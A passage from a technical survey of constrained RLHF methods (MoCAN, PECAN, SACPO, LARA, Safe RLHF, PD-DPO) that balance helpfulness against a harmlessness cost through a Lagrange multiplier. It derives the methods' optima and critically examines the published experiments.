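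The exact optimum π_λ could favour responses too rare to appear in 128 samples, so the sample-based prediction may differ considerably from it. The trained models still ended up near the prediction, possibly because training moved them about as far as picking the best of 128 responses would, which may be well short of π_λ.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated multiplier. They assume that rewards lie between −R and R and costs between −C and C, that the search covers λ from 0 to Λ, that λ* lies strictly inside this range, and that D curves upwards by at least some fixed amount throughout the range. With N prompts and K responses per prompt, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N and 1/√K, but the constant in front of 1/√K grows like exp(4(R + Λ·C)/β). Even with R = C = 1, Λ = 2 and β = 1, keeping this part of the error in the slope of D below 0.1 would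 take more than 600 billion responses per prompt. The theorem shows that the estimate converges, but a developer deciding how many responses to sample will learn more from plotting the estimated λ* against the sample size.

### When the scores come from limited data

MoCAN needs both scoring models in advance. Latham and Moharrami instead start from a fixed set of comparisons that two sources have labelled, and they cannot collect more. In their motivating case, a developer maximises a target population's average reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a minimum. Their mathematics also covers helpfulness and harmlessness labels, if the cost is minus the harmlessness reward and the cost limit d is minus the minimum.

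The algorithm fits both reward functions to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and calculates how far each estimate could be from the true function. It then applies the earlier test of Slater's condition to the estimated costs, with an added margin for estimation error. If the estimates pass, then with high probability some policy strictly satisfies the true constraint.

The remaining slack also bounds the multiplier, so the algorithm can minimise the estimated dual function over a finite interval, updating only λ. The guarantee limits how far the policy at the final λ can exceed the cost limit and how much of the objective it can lose. Latham and Moharrami also give a more conservative version for developers who want a certificate that the true constraint holds.

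These guarantees need strong assumptions:

- The sets of prompts and responses are finite, and the reference policy gives every response some probability.
- Each true reward is a linear function of known features. A frozen neural network can supply the features, but the statistical bound doesn't automatically apply to a reward model whose whole network is trained on the comparisons.
- The comparisons vary enough to determine the weights on those features.
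- Slater's condition holds.
- The algorithm can calculate averages over prompts and over each π_λ exactly.

For a language model, the last assumption is the hardest to meet. A system that chooses from a short list of candidate answers can compute exact averages, but a language model has far too many possible responses to sum over. Latham and Moharrami acknowledge this and say that approximate policies and sampled slopes would need a separate analysis.

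The error margin also widens quickly as the largest permitted reward B grows. With a lot of data, it is proportional to 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), which is about 9.5 for B = 1 and 22,000 for B = 5. When two responses have very different scores, nearly everyone prefers the same one, so the comparison gives little information about the size of the gap.

Chittepu and colleagues account for sampling error but assume that the scores are known. Latham and Moharrami account for errors in the scores but assume exact averages. A developer who runs MoCAN with learned scores and 128 responses per prompt has both kinds of error, and neither theorem covers the combination.

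### Getting the scores from tuned language models

Some developers have helpfulness and safety labels but no separate scoring models. For them, Huang and colleagues propose PECAN, which reads the scores off the probabilities of tuned language models. It first trains one copy of the reference model on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels, both with DPO and KL coefficient β. Call the results π_help and π_safe. If both runs reach their optimum, the formula for the optimal policy gives:

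r(x, y) = β·log(π_help(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x,

−c(x, y) = β·log(π_safe(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Terms that depend only on the prompt don't affect the optimal policy, so PECAN can use this score in place of r − λ·c:

β·log(π_help/π_ref) + λ·β·log(π_safe/π_ref).

The target policy is then π_help multiplied by (π_safe/π_ref)^λ and rescaled. PECAN finds λ* by minimising the dual function with these log-ratios as scores. It then labels pairs with the new score and trains a third model on them.

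PECAN sets its limit relative to the reference policy because preference labels don't determine the zero of the cost scale. It only needs the average of log(π_safe/π_ref) under the reference policy, which it can estimate from the same samples. This average equals minus the KL divergence from π_ref to π_safe. The method also works with existing models that other developers tuned from the same reference, if their KL coefficients are known. Each log-ratio then uses its own model's coefficient instead of β.

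A developer who starts with only labels has to train two preliminary language models and then a final one, and only the final run uses λ*. In GPT-4-turbo's comparisons, PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the preliminary models, whose log-probabilities gave less well-calibrated predictions of human preferences than the scoring models did. They didn't test whether PECAN meets its limit, saying it has no cost model to measure against, so the good predictions for MoCAN may not carry over to PECAN.

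### Training for helpfulness first and safety second

The two-stage method of Wachi and colleagues, called SACPO, also uses preference labels directly. Its second-stage KL coefficient, β/λ, follows from the fixed-weight objective.

Let π_help be the result of the first stage, so that β·log(π_help/π_ref) = r − β·log Z₀(x), where Z₀ is the normalising sum at λ = 0. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy splits into two parts:

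KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_help) + E[log(π_help/π_ref)].

Substituting both into the fixed-weight objective makes the reward cancel:

E[r − λ·c] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −λ·E[c] − β·KL(π ‖ π_help) + β·E_x[log Z₀(x)].

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. Dividing the rest by λ leaves:

maximise −E[c] − (β/λ)·KL(π ‖ π_help).

The second stage is ordinary RLHF with the negative of the cost as the reward, the helpful model π_help as the reference policy and β/λ as the KL coefficient. A higher weight λ on cost gives a smaller coefficient, so the second stage can move the model further from π_help. In the three-response example, the first stage gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The second stage, with a coefficient of 1/1.0645, or about 0.94, changes these to 0.39, 0.43 and 0.18, which is the constrained optimum.

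Because each stage is a separate alignment problem, a developer can use different data and a different algorithm for each. Wachi and colleagues tried combinations of DPO and KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. They started from the reproduced Alpaca-7B model and had GPT-4 compare each result with it. Training for helpfulness with either algorithm and then for safety with DPO improved harmlessness substantially and reduced helpfulness slightly. Using DPO for safety first and helpfulness second gave comparable results, as the theory predicts. Using DPO for helpfulness and then KTO for safety did much worse than using DPO for both, and Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO suits safety training poorly. The exact optimum would be the same for any algorithm that solves the same problem, so the gap shows that the choice of algorithm still matters once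 the objective is fixed.

SACPO's weakness is that it needs the right β/λ before the second stage starts but has no step for finding λ*. Wachi and colleagues call this an unresolved issue. They tried a range of β/λ values and showed how the balance between helpfulness and safety changed. Their error bound includes a term that grows exponentially with the error in λ divided by β, so a poor guess could lead to a large error. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism, objecting that a conservatively chosen λ may not solve the original problem.

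To reduce the cost of guessing, Wachi and colleagues suggest training the second stage once with a deliberately high weight λ_high and then averaging its network parameters with those of the helpful model. There is some theory behind this. The log-probabilities of π_λ change linearly with λ, apart from the normalising term, so a policy at an intermediate weight is a rescaled geometric average of the two endpoints:

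π_λ ∝ π_help^(1−q) · π_high^q, with q = λ/λ_high.

In the experiment, β/λ_high was 0.01 and β was 0.1, so λ_high was 10. The safer model had a share of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in the merge, which would correspond to weights of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 if averaging parameters were the same as averaging log-probabilities. The two methods differ, but their results may be close when both models started from the same parameters. The merged models did better than a simple average of one model tuned only for helpfulness and another tuned only for safety. The developer still has to choose q, but testing each value takes an evaluation instead of a training run.

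The dual function could supply the missing λ*. Averages over the reference policy that include the factor exp(r/β) can be rewritten as averages over π_help, which gives:

D(λ) = D(0) + β·E_x[log E_help[exp(−λ·(c − d)/β)]],

where E_help is the average over responses from π_help. Huang and colleagues derive an equivalent form for PECAN. A developer using SACPO could therefore finish the first stage, sample from the helpful model, score the samples for cost, compute λ*, and set the second KL coefficient to β/λ*. This requires a cost score, which SACPO otherwise does without. If λ* comes out as zero, the helpful model already meets the limit and the second stage is unnecessary.

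### Applying the weight when the model answers

The weight can also be used without any training. In LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, a developer computes λ* from a sample and then uses r − λ*·c to choose among responses from an unchanged model. The calibration is much like MoCAN's, except that it finds λ* by binary search. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so the search can halve the interval at each step by checking whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit. It has no step size to tune.

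The simplest way to use the result is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest r − λ*·c. LARA can also guide generation token by token, by adding a score for the unfinished response to the log-probability of each possible next token. Chittepu and colleagues describe the token-level version as a heuristic, because following π_λ exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation of the response.

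For best-of-N they claim that λ* keeps its exact meaning. That seems too strong, since best-of-N doesn't sample from π_λ. It has no β, and its distance from the reference policy depends on N. They tested several limits on Llama-3.2-3B with N = 20, after calibrating on 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts:

| Limit d | Calculated λ* | Average cost with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
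| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | – |

The method met every limit for which it found a weight, but for limits between −3.50 and −4.25 it overshot, bringing the average cost about 0.13 lower than required. With no weight on cost, best-of-20 averages −3.503, just within the limit of −3.50, yet the calibration gives a positive weight. The mismatch between best-of-20 and π_λ or differences between the calibration and test prompts could explain this. Chittepu and colleagues also suggest resampling the calibration prompts and using one of the higher estimates of λ* as a precaution, which would also produce an overshoot.

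Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies the weight by about ten, because the limit is approaching the lowest average cost that selection can reach. No weight meets a limit of −5.00. MoCAN might still meet it, because training can change the model, while selection can only choose among 20 of the model's own responses.

Chittepu and colleagues then compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using different reward and cost models from those that guided selection. This avoids the circularity in the main MoCAN test. For Llama-3.2-3B, the limit was −4 and λ* was about 0.6. Best-of-N with no weight on cost gave very harmful responses, while a weight of 2.0 gave less helpful responses than λ* with little further gain in safety. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and safety overall, and best-of-N with λ* had the best balance among methods that leave the model unchanged. The token-level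 methods did poorly, and on Llama all of them were less helpful than the starting model.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a second judge, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but it gave best-of-N similar ratings at λ = 0, λ* and 2.0. The researchers attribute this to the judge not separating helpfulness from harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but a less favourable explanation would also fit the similar ratings. Changing the weight may change the scores without changing the responses enough for an outside judge to rate them differently.

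LARA suits developers whose limits change often, because a new limit requires only a new search over stored scores. But it takes more compute after deployment. With N = 20, the model has to write 20 responses for every answer a user sees, and both scoring models have to score each of them.

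## Adjusting the multiplier during training, and how fixed weights compare

Safe RLHF starts with a guess for the multiplier and corrects it during training, rather than computing λ* in advance. Each correction depends on how harmful the model's latest responses are. Because these responses come from the current policy, the method doesn't need to predict that policy's harmfulness from samples of the reference policy. However, the trained model then depends on how the multiplier is updated as well as on the objective.

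### Safe RLHF's training loop

Dai and colleagues train the policy with PPO, which needs feedback on every token. One pass through their loop works as follows:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each complete response.
2. For every token, the algorithm computes β·log(π/π_ref). It subtracts this KL term from the reward and adds it to the cost, so moving away from the reference policy counts against the policy twice.
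3. It estimates two advantages for each token. The reward advantage A_r is the amount by which the token raises the expected reward above what the algorithm predicted before that token, and the cost advantage A_c is the same quantity for cost.
4. PPO changes the policy in the direction that increases (A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ).
5. The multiplier changes by the rule ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E[c] − d), where α is a learning rate. A moving average of recent scores from the cost model supplies E[c].

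Updating ln λ keeps the multiplier positive. The factor λ in the update comes from the chain rule, and it makes the multiplier rise faster than it falls. If α = 0.01, as in the first training round, and λ starts at 1, λ doubles in about 17 steps when the average cost is three units above the limit and halves in about 33 steps when it is three units below.

Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1, started λ at 0.5 or 1, and raised α to 0.04 after the first round. Their objective also included a term for training on ordinary instruction data throughout, which the derivation below omits. If the policy could set its response probabilities for each prompt independently, this term would affect only the prompts in the instruction data. A real network shares its parameters across all prompts, so the term can affect its responses to other prompts too.

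PPO normally clips its objective, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update. The published Safe RLHF formula clips the reward and cost parts in the same way, but the cost enters with the opposite sign, so clipping no longer removes that incentive for the cost part. This may be only a slip in the notation. If the code follows the formula, however, Safe RLHF with λ held constant is a slightly different algorithm from PPO on r − λ·c.

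### Where the loop settles

Suppose first that λ stays constant. Over a whole response, the policy is maximising the average of

[(r − β·log(π/π_ref)) − λ·(c + β·log(π/π_ref))]/(1 + λ) = (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) − β·log(π/π_ref).

This is ordinary RLHF with (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) as the reward, so the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − λ·c(x, y))/(β(1 + λ))).

The policy is the same as the fixed-weight policy for w = λ, except that its KL coefficient is β(1 + λ) instead of β. The KL penalty is therefore twice as strong at λ = 1 and six times as strong at λ = 5.

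The stronger penalty comes from putting the KL term in both scores, not from dividing by 1 + λ, because dividing an objective by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. SafePO, a safe reinforcement learning library, also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, according to its *Lagrangian Methods* documentation. If Safe RLHF put the KL term only in the reward, the division would change the size of the training steps but leave the optimum at π_λ.

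If λ is adjusted during training, it stops changing when average cost equals the limit d. The policy then solves the constrained problem with that limit and a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ). The developer never chooses this coefficient directly, since it depends on the final value of λ.

In the three-response example with β = 1 and d = 0, the loop settles at λ ≈ 1.35, compared with λ* ≈ 1.06 for the exact problem:

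| | λ | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Average cost | Average reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.038 |
| Safe RLHF's loop | 1.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0 | 1.19 | 0.019 |

Both policies meet the limit, but Safe RLHF's policy stays closer to the reference policy and gets slightly less reward. If a developer used the final multiplier from a Safe RLHF run as a fixed weight with the original β, the result would be a third policy. With a weight of 1.35 and β = 1, that policy's average cost is −0.18, so it is more cautious than the limit requires. To reproduce the Safe RLHF result, the developer must also multiply β by 1 + λ.

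The double KL term also sets a lower bound on average cost. As λ grows, (r − λ·c)/(1 + λ) approaches −c, so the policy approaches π_ref·exp(−c/β), which has an average cost of about −0.50 in the example. The exact problem can meet a cost limit of −0.8, with λ* at about 3.8, but Safe RLHF's loop would keep raising λ forever without reaching that limit. The lower bound probably matters little at β = 0.1, because exp(−10·c) already favours low-cost responses very strongly.

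Average cost responds differently to the multiplier as well. Under Safe RLHF's formula, it changes with λ at the rate

−E_x[Var(c) + Cov(r, c)]/(β(1 + λ)²).

On prompts where the more helpful answers are also more harmful, the covariance is positive and raising λ lowers cost. Where the helpful answers are mostly the harmless ones, the covariance is negative and can outweigh the variance. If it does, raising λ weakens the reward's pull towards harmless answers faster than it adds pressure from the cost model, so average cost rises. In the exact problem, raising λ never raises average cost. It would take an unusual set of prompts for this to happen on average, but the feedback in step 5 assumes that it doesn't.

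### Seven fixed weights against one adaptive multiplier

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with PPO on r − w·c, with w fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They measured how often each trained model's responses beat those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B, on helpfulness and, separately, on harmlessness. They plot the win rates as points and draw a curve through the fixed-weight results.

Dai and colleagues conclude that all seven fixed weights did worse than Safe RLHF. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to Safe RLHF's changing multiplier, which falls once the model is safe enough, so training doesn't over-optimize harmlessness.

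This appears to contradict the equivalence, because if every run reached its optimum, no adaptive run could have both a higher J and a lower average cost than a fixed-weight run at the right weight. So either the training runs didn't reach the optimum of the same problem, or win rates don't measure what the runs were optimising. Some of the possible explanations fit better than others.

Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.5 and 1 but nothing in between. Huang and colleagues, who started from the same model with β = 0.1, predicted that raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower average cost by a further 2.3 units, so a better compromise could easily lie between the two weights Dai and colleagues tried. But a coarse grid can't explain a win on both measures. Along the exact trade-off curve, a higher weight always means lower cost and lower J, so a missing weight would give a result between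 its neighbours on each measure.

The strength of the KL penalty probably differed too. Safe RLHF's KL coefficient is β(1 + λ), and Dai and colleagues don't state whether they normalised the fixed-weight runs the same way. If they ran ordinary PPO on r − w·c, the KL coefficient stayed at β. At w = 10, Safe RLHF's formula would have given 11β, which is 11 times the baseline's coefficient.

A weaker KL penalty should help the baseline on the reward and cost models' own scores, because the policy has more freedom to improve them. In the three-response example, Safe RLHF's policy got a reward of 1.19, and the exact optimum got 1.21 at the same cost. The baseline could lose this advantage, or even do worse, when someone else judges the responses, because a policy with more freedom can exploit more of the scoring models' mistakes. That would fit the published result, but it would support using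 a stronger KL penalty, which a developer can do with a fixed weight.

What about the changing multiplier itself? Consider idealised training that adjusts log-probabilities directly, starting from the reference policy. Each step of size η adds η·(r − λ·c) to the log-probability of every response and pulls it back towards π_ref by a fraction η·β. After k steps with any sequence of multipliers, the policy has the form

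π_k ∝ π_ref·exp(a_k·r − b_k·c),

where a_k and b_k are numbers that depend on the step sizes and the past multipliers. This is exactly the best policy for the fixed weight b_k/a_k and the KL coefficient 1/a_k. The weight b_k/a_k is an average of the multipliers used so far, with recent ones counting more. The same holds for Safe RLHF's version of the step, except that a higher λ also makes a_k smaller.

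So in the idealised case, some fixed weight and KL coefficient β could produce any policy that an adaptive run visits, even if the run stops long before it settles. The seven baselines varied the weight but apparently used a single β, so they covered only some of those combinations. Changing the multiplier during training could still matter for a real network, where noise, clipping and shared parameters make the order of updates important. Dai and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate any such effect.

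For fairness, they also used the same procedure to select a checkpoint for every method. They evaluated models from different steps of each run, using a small set of human judgements and scores from another pair of reward and cost models, and kept one that seemed well trained but not over-optimised. This may still favour the adaptive run, because its multiplier changes and its checkpoints therefore cover a wider range of trade-offs.

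The selected Safe RLHF model may not have been near the point where the loop settles either. The limit in the first round was 0, but the average-cost axis in the published training plot extends down to −6. If average cost fell that low, the loop had far overshot the limit and the multiplier was still decreasing.

Finally, Dai and colleagues don't report runs with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much the points on the plot would vary between runs. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that Safe RLHF as a whole did better than a quick search over fixed weights, but weak evidence that adapting the multiplier caused the improvement. A cleaner test would take the multiplier from a finished Safe RLHF run, hold it constant from the first step of a new run with the same normalisation, and repeat both versions with several seeds.

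### A controlled sweep outside language models

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this test on simulated robots. They used eight standard tasks in which a robot earns reward for moving or reaching goals and incurs cost for entering hazards or going too fast. For each task, they trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per weight. They then picked the best fixed weight for each of two cost limits and compared it with two adaptive rules.

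The first rule is plain gradient ascent, which adds a multiple of the current excess cost to λ at every update. The second is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which comes from control engineering. It sets λ from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate at which cost is rising, although Spoor and colleagues gave the rate a weight of zero. All three methods used versions of PPO.

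The results for the four navigation tasks are below. Each cell gives the average return (total reward), with average cost in brackets.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed weight | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
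| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4) | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9) | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

Among the methods that stayed within the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in three of the eight rows, PID in three and the fixed weight in one. In the remaining row, Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, two of them by only half a unit. Gradient ascent's three wins were all at the tight limit, while PID's were all at the loose one. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best and that the ranking depends on the chosen limit.

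These results don't show that adaptation generally finds better trade-offs. In Circle with a limit of 10, the fixed weight had both a higher return and a lower cost than either adaptive rule. In Push with a limit of 25, PID beat the fixed weight on both, though the difference in return was small compared with the variation between seeds. More often, the fixed weight did not bring the cost close to the limit. In Circle with a limit of 25, it used less than a fifth of the permitted cost, while both adaptive rules came much closer to using all of it.

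The theory predicts this pattern because these tasks have no KL penalty and the best policy can jump across the limit, as in the three-response example with β = 0. Hitting a limit with a fixed weight is therefore probably easier in RLHF than the robot results suggest, especially when β is large.

Searching for a fixed weight by trial takes many training runs. The sweep of fixed weights used 2,000 of the 2,480 runs in the study by Spoor and colleagues. An adaptive rule needs one run per limit and seed, although it has its own settings to tune. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, the software library used in the study, these algorithms are sensitive to the starting value of λ and its learning rate. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the constraint.

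Spoor and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training. This is a limitation that matters for language models, because a run whose cost swings above and below the limit can look good on that average even if the final policy is far from the limit.

### Why the updates can cycle

The swings come from a delay between the two updates. While average cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time cost has fallen to the limit, λ is higher than it needs to be, so cost keeps falling. λ then drops until cost has climbed back to the limit, and by that point λ is too low.

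Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which one player chooses x to maximise a product and the other chooses y to minimise it. With single numbers, the product is x·y and the solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size s at the same time, the update is

x ← x + s·y, y ← y − s·x.

Each step rotates the point (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + s²). With s = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps. The average of all the points stays near zero, which is why the average can be proved good even while the last point gets steadily worse.

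This example has nothing like the KL penalty in it, and the penalty helps. Take a single prompt and a policy near the solution. Write u for the excess cost E[c] − d, δ for λ − λ*, and V for the variance of cost across responses. With idealised training steps of size η for the policy and α for the multiplier, one round of alternating updates changes the two errors by

Δu = −η·β·u − η·V·δ, and then Δδ = α·u.

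For small steps, these are the equations of a spring with friction. The friction term, η·β, comes entirely from the KL penalty. The errors oscillate if 4·α·V is greater than η·β², and otherwise they die away without oscillating.

In the three-response example with α = η, one full cycle shrinks a swing to less than 1% of its size when β = 1, but only to about 64% when β = 0.1. At β = 0, the swings continue indefinitely without shrinking. So constrained RLHF with a KL penalty should usually spiral inwards if the steps are small and accurate, but at the low values of β that developers use, this can take longer than the training run. Measuring cost with a moving average makes the problem worse, because the average partly reflects earlier versions of the policy.

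The simplest remedy is to make α small compared with η, so that the policy nearly adapts to each value of the multiplier before the next update. Spoor and colleagues trace the convergence theory for this approach to a 2005 result that requires the multiplier to change on a slower timescale than the policy. The drawback is that a bad starting multiplier takes a long time to correct. PID control instead makes λ respond to the current excess with strength K_P. In the spring equations, this raises the friction from η·β to η·(β + V·K_P), so the swings die away faster even when β is small.

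### Averaging over the run: primal-dual DPO

Another response is to accept the cycling and guarantee only the average. Du and colleagues do this with PD-DPO, which learns from preference pairs and alternates between training a policy and updating λ.

PD-DPO first trains a helpful model π_help with DPO on the helpfulness labels. It then needs to train for r − λ·c, although nobody has labelled pairs according to that combination. Du and colleagues solve the formula for the optimal policy for c instead:

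c = (1/λ)·(r − β·log(π/π_ref) − a term that depends only on the prompt).

They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model for the harmlessness labels and use π_help to supply the reward. The loss for a pair with a safer response y_s and a more harmful response y_h is then

−log σ((β/λ)·[log(π(y_s | x)/π_help(y_s | x)) − log(π(y_h | x)/π_help(y_h | x))]).

Du and colleagues include π_ref in the loss, but the π_ref terms cancel. For a fixed λ, the resulting loss is the same as the second-stage loss of SACPO, Wachi and colleagues' two-stage method, when that stage uses DPO.

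PD-DPO adds a way to find λ. After training a policy at the current λ, it samples responses and asks people several times whether each one is safe. It then estimates each response's cost by applying the inverse of the function σ to the share of "unsafe" answers. The algorithm averages these estimates, raises or lowers λ accordingly, and trains again. After K rounds, it returns one of the K policies, chosen at random.

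With high probability, the shortfall in the objective and the excess over the cost limit both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors due to limited data. This guarantee assumes that Slater's condition holds, scores are bounded, the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, and the developer knows an upper bound on λ*. The data errors are small only if the preference pairs cover the responses the policies give. A second version of the algorithm removes this dependence on the original data by collecting new pairs during training.

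Since the guarantee covers a random choice among K policies, a particular policy from the run may do much worse than average. Each round also requires training a model from start to finish, so a large K would take a great deal of compute.

Du and colleagues therefore simplified the method in their experiments. One version kept the multiplier λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other, PD-DPO-adaLag, started from the finished λ = 2 model and trained it for 20 more steps while adjusting λ, using a published cost model instead of human judgements. The multiplier rose and then fell, as expected if it cycles. Du and colleagues report that the extra training took less than an hour and significantly improved performance over the λ = 2 model.

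This is a poor test of adaptation. The adaptive model had additional training and information from a cost model that the fixed versions never used, and either could account for an improvement. The figures in the paper's appendix are also hard to reconcile with the claim. All of them come from the same scoring models and the same test prompts:

| Model | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
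| Fixed λ = 3 | −10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.495 (the chosen setting) | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive, limit 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

The fixed-weight model has a far lower cost than any of the adaptive models, and a higher reward than all but the last. Loosening the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raises average cost by about 1.5, but the rise would have been 0.005 if the runs had settled and training and evaluation had used the same cost model. The evaluation used a different cost model from the one that updated λ, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a change 300 times too large. After 20 steps, the final model probably depends more on the value of λ when training stopped than on the limit.

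The comparison with SACPO shows how much training details can matter. The released SACPO model used β/λ = 0.025, which corresponds to λ = 4 at Du and colleagues' β of 0.1, yet they report that PD-DPO did better. If both SACPO stages used DPO, the two methods had the same objective at λ = 4, so the difference must come from details such as the learning rate, the batch size or the starting model. Such details could also produce a modest gap between a fixed and an adaptive multiplier, which makes such a gap hard to interpret.

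### Making the last policy converge

Developers normally deploy the last policy, so a guarantee for that policy would be more useful. Li and colleagues obtain one with an "optimistic" primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier, each based on a prediction of the other's next update.

Each iteration has two rounds of updates. In the first, the algorithm computes a provisional policy using the previous multiplier, and a provisional multiplier using the previous policy's cost. It then returns to the iteration's starting point and makes the actual updates, using the provisional multiplier to update the policy and the provisional policy's cost to update the multiplier. Each actual update therefore uses an estimate of the other variable's next value, which removes much of the delay that causes the cycling. In the game with x·y and a step size of 0.1, the optimistic version reduces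 the distance from the solution by about 40% over 100 steps, while the simultaneous updates increased it by 64%.

Li and colleagues prove that, when the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, the last iterates of the policy and multiplier converge to the solution of the constrained problem. They assume Slater's condition, bounded scores, and a reference policy that gives every response a probability above some positive minimum. For a neural network policy, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on estimation errors and how well the network can represent the required policies.

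The suggested step sizes are small. The policy update includes a second KL penalty, which keeps the new policy close to the previous one. For a single constraint, the suggested coefficient on this penalty is three times the largest possible score. If scores can reach 10 and β = 0.1, that coefficient is 30, and the KL penalty towards the reference policy closes only about 0.3% of the remaining gap in log-probabilities at each iteration. A developer would presumably try larger steps, but the proof's guarantee does not cover them.

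The one-shot approach avoids cycling because λ stays fixed while the policy trains. Li and colleagues object that its multiplier comes from the ideal policy π_λ, which a trained network may not match. This is a real weakness, and measuring cost during training corrects for it. But a developer could start from the one-shot estimate and allow small corrections, which would shorten the search and limit the multiplier's swings.

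### Normalising scores within a group

The weight can also change without anyone updating λ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With a reward and a cost, the developer has to decide whether to combine the scores before or after this normalization.

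Suppose the developer normalises each score separately and then combines them. Write σ_r and σ_c for the standard deviations of reward and cost within the group, and r̄ and c̄ for the averages. The advantage of a response is

(r − r̄)/σ_r − λ·(c − c̄)/σ_c = (1/σ_r)·[(r − r̄) − λ·(σ_r/σ_c)·(c − c̄)].

The weight on cost is therefore λ·σ_r/σ_c, and the KL coefficient is effectively β·σ_r. Both differ from prompt to prompt and change during training as the policy's responses become more or less varied.

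For example, reward might have a standard deviation of 1 on each of two prompts. On a dangerous prompt, some responses comply and others refuse, so cost has a standard deviation of 4 and its effective weight is λ/4. On a harmless prompt, every response is safe and cost has a standard deviation of only 0.1, mostly from noise in the cost model. Its effective weight there is 10λ, 40 times as high. Training will therefore sacrifice helpfulness on harmless prompts for tiny and possibly meaningless reductions in the cost score, while giving cost much less weight on the dangerous prompt.

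An adaptive multiplier can still bring average cost to the limit, but it can't correct this, because it scales the weight on all prompts in the same proportion and the factor of 40 remains. The constrained optimum needs the same weight on every prompt. Otherwise the developer could keep more reward at the same average cost by shifting harm reduction to prompts where it sacrifices less reward.

Computing r − λ·c before normalising avoids the problem with the weight, which is then λ for every prompt. The KL coefficient still varies, because it is now β times the group's standard deviation of r − λ·c, so prompts whose responses have very different combined scores get a stronger penalty than prompts whose responses score similarly. To keep both the weight and the KL coefficient constant, the developer can subtract the group average and skip the division, or divide by a standard deviation estimated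 once over the whole set of prompts.

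## What separate labels, separate models and a stated threshold add

The combined reward r − λ·c still needs two scores for every response, so the equivalence is no reason to stop collecting two kinds of label or fitting two models. The need for a threshold is easier to dispute, because a developer who already knows λ* could fix the weight at that value and train without one.

### One label or two

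Dai and colleagues' annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. To see what separating these judgments achieved, Dai and colleagues also had the responses from their first training round annotated with a single overall preference.

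Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. The differences are larger relative to chance, since people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Agreement was about 19 points above chance on helpfulness and 17 on safety, compared with 12 on the overall preference.

The researchers also compared a sample of the labels with their own judgement. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. This is weaker evidence, because they rejected any batch that scored below 90% and don't report how many they rejected. Early discussions with the annotation team suggested that annotators might struggle to separate the two judgements, and the researchers wrote two guides to help them.

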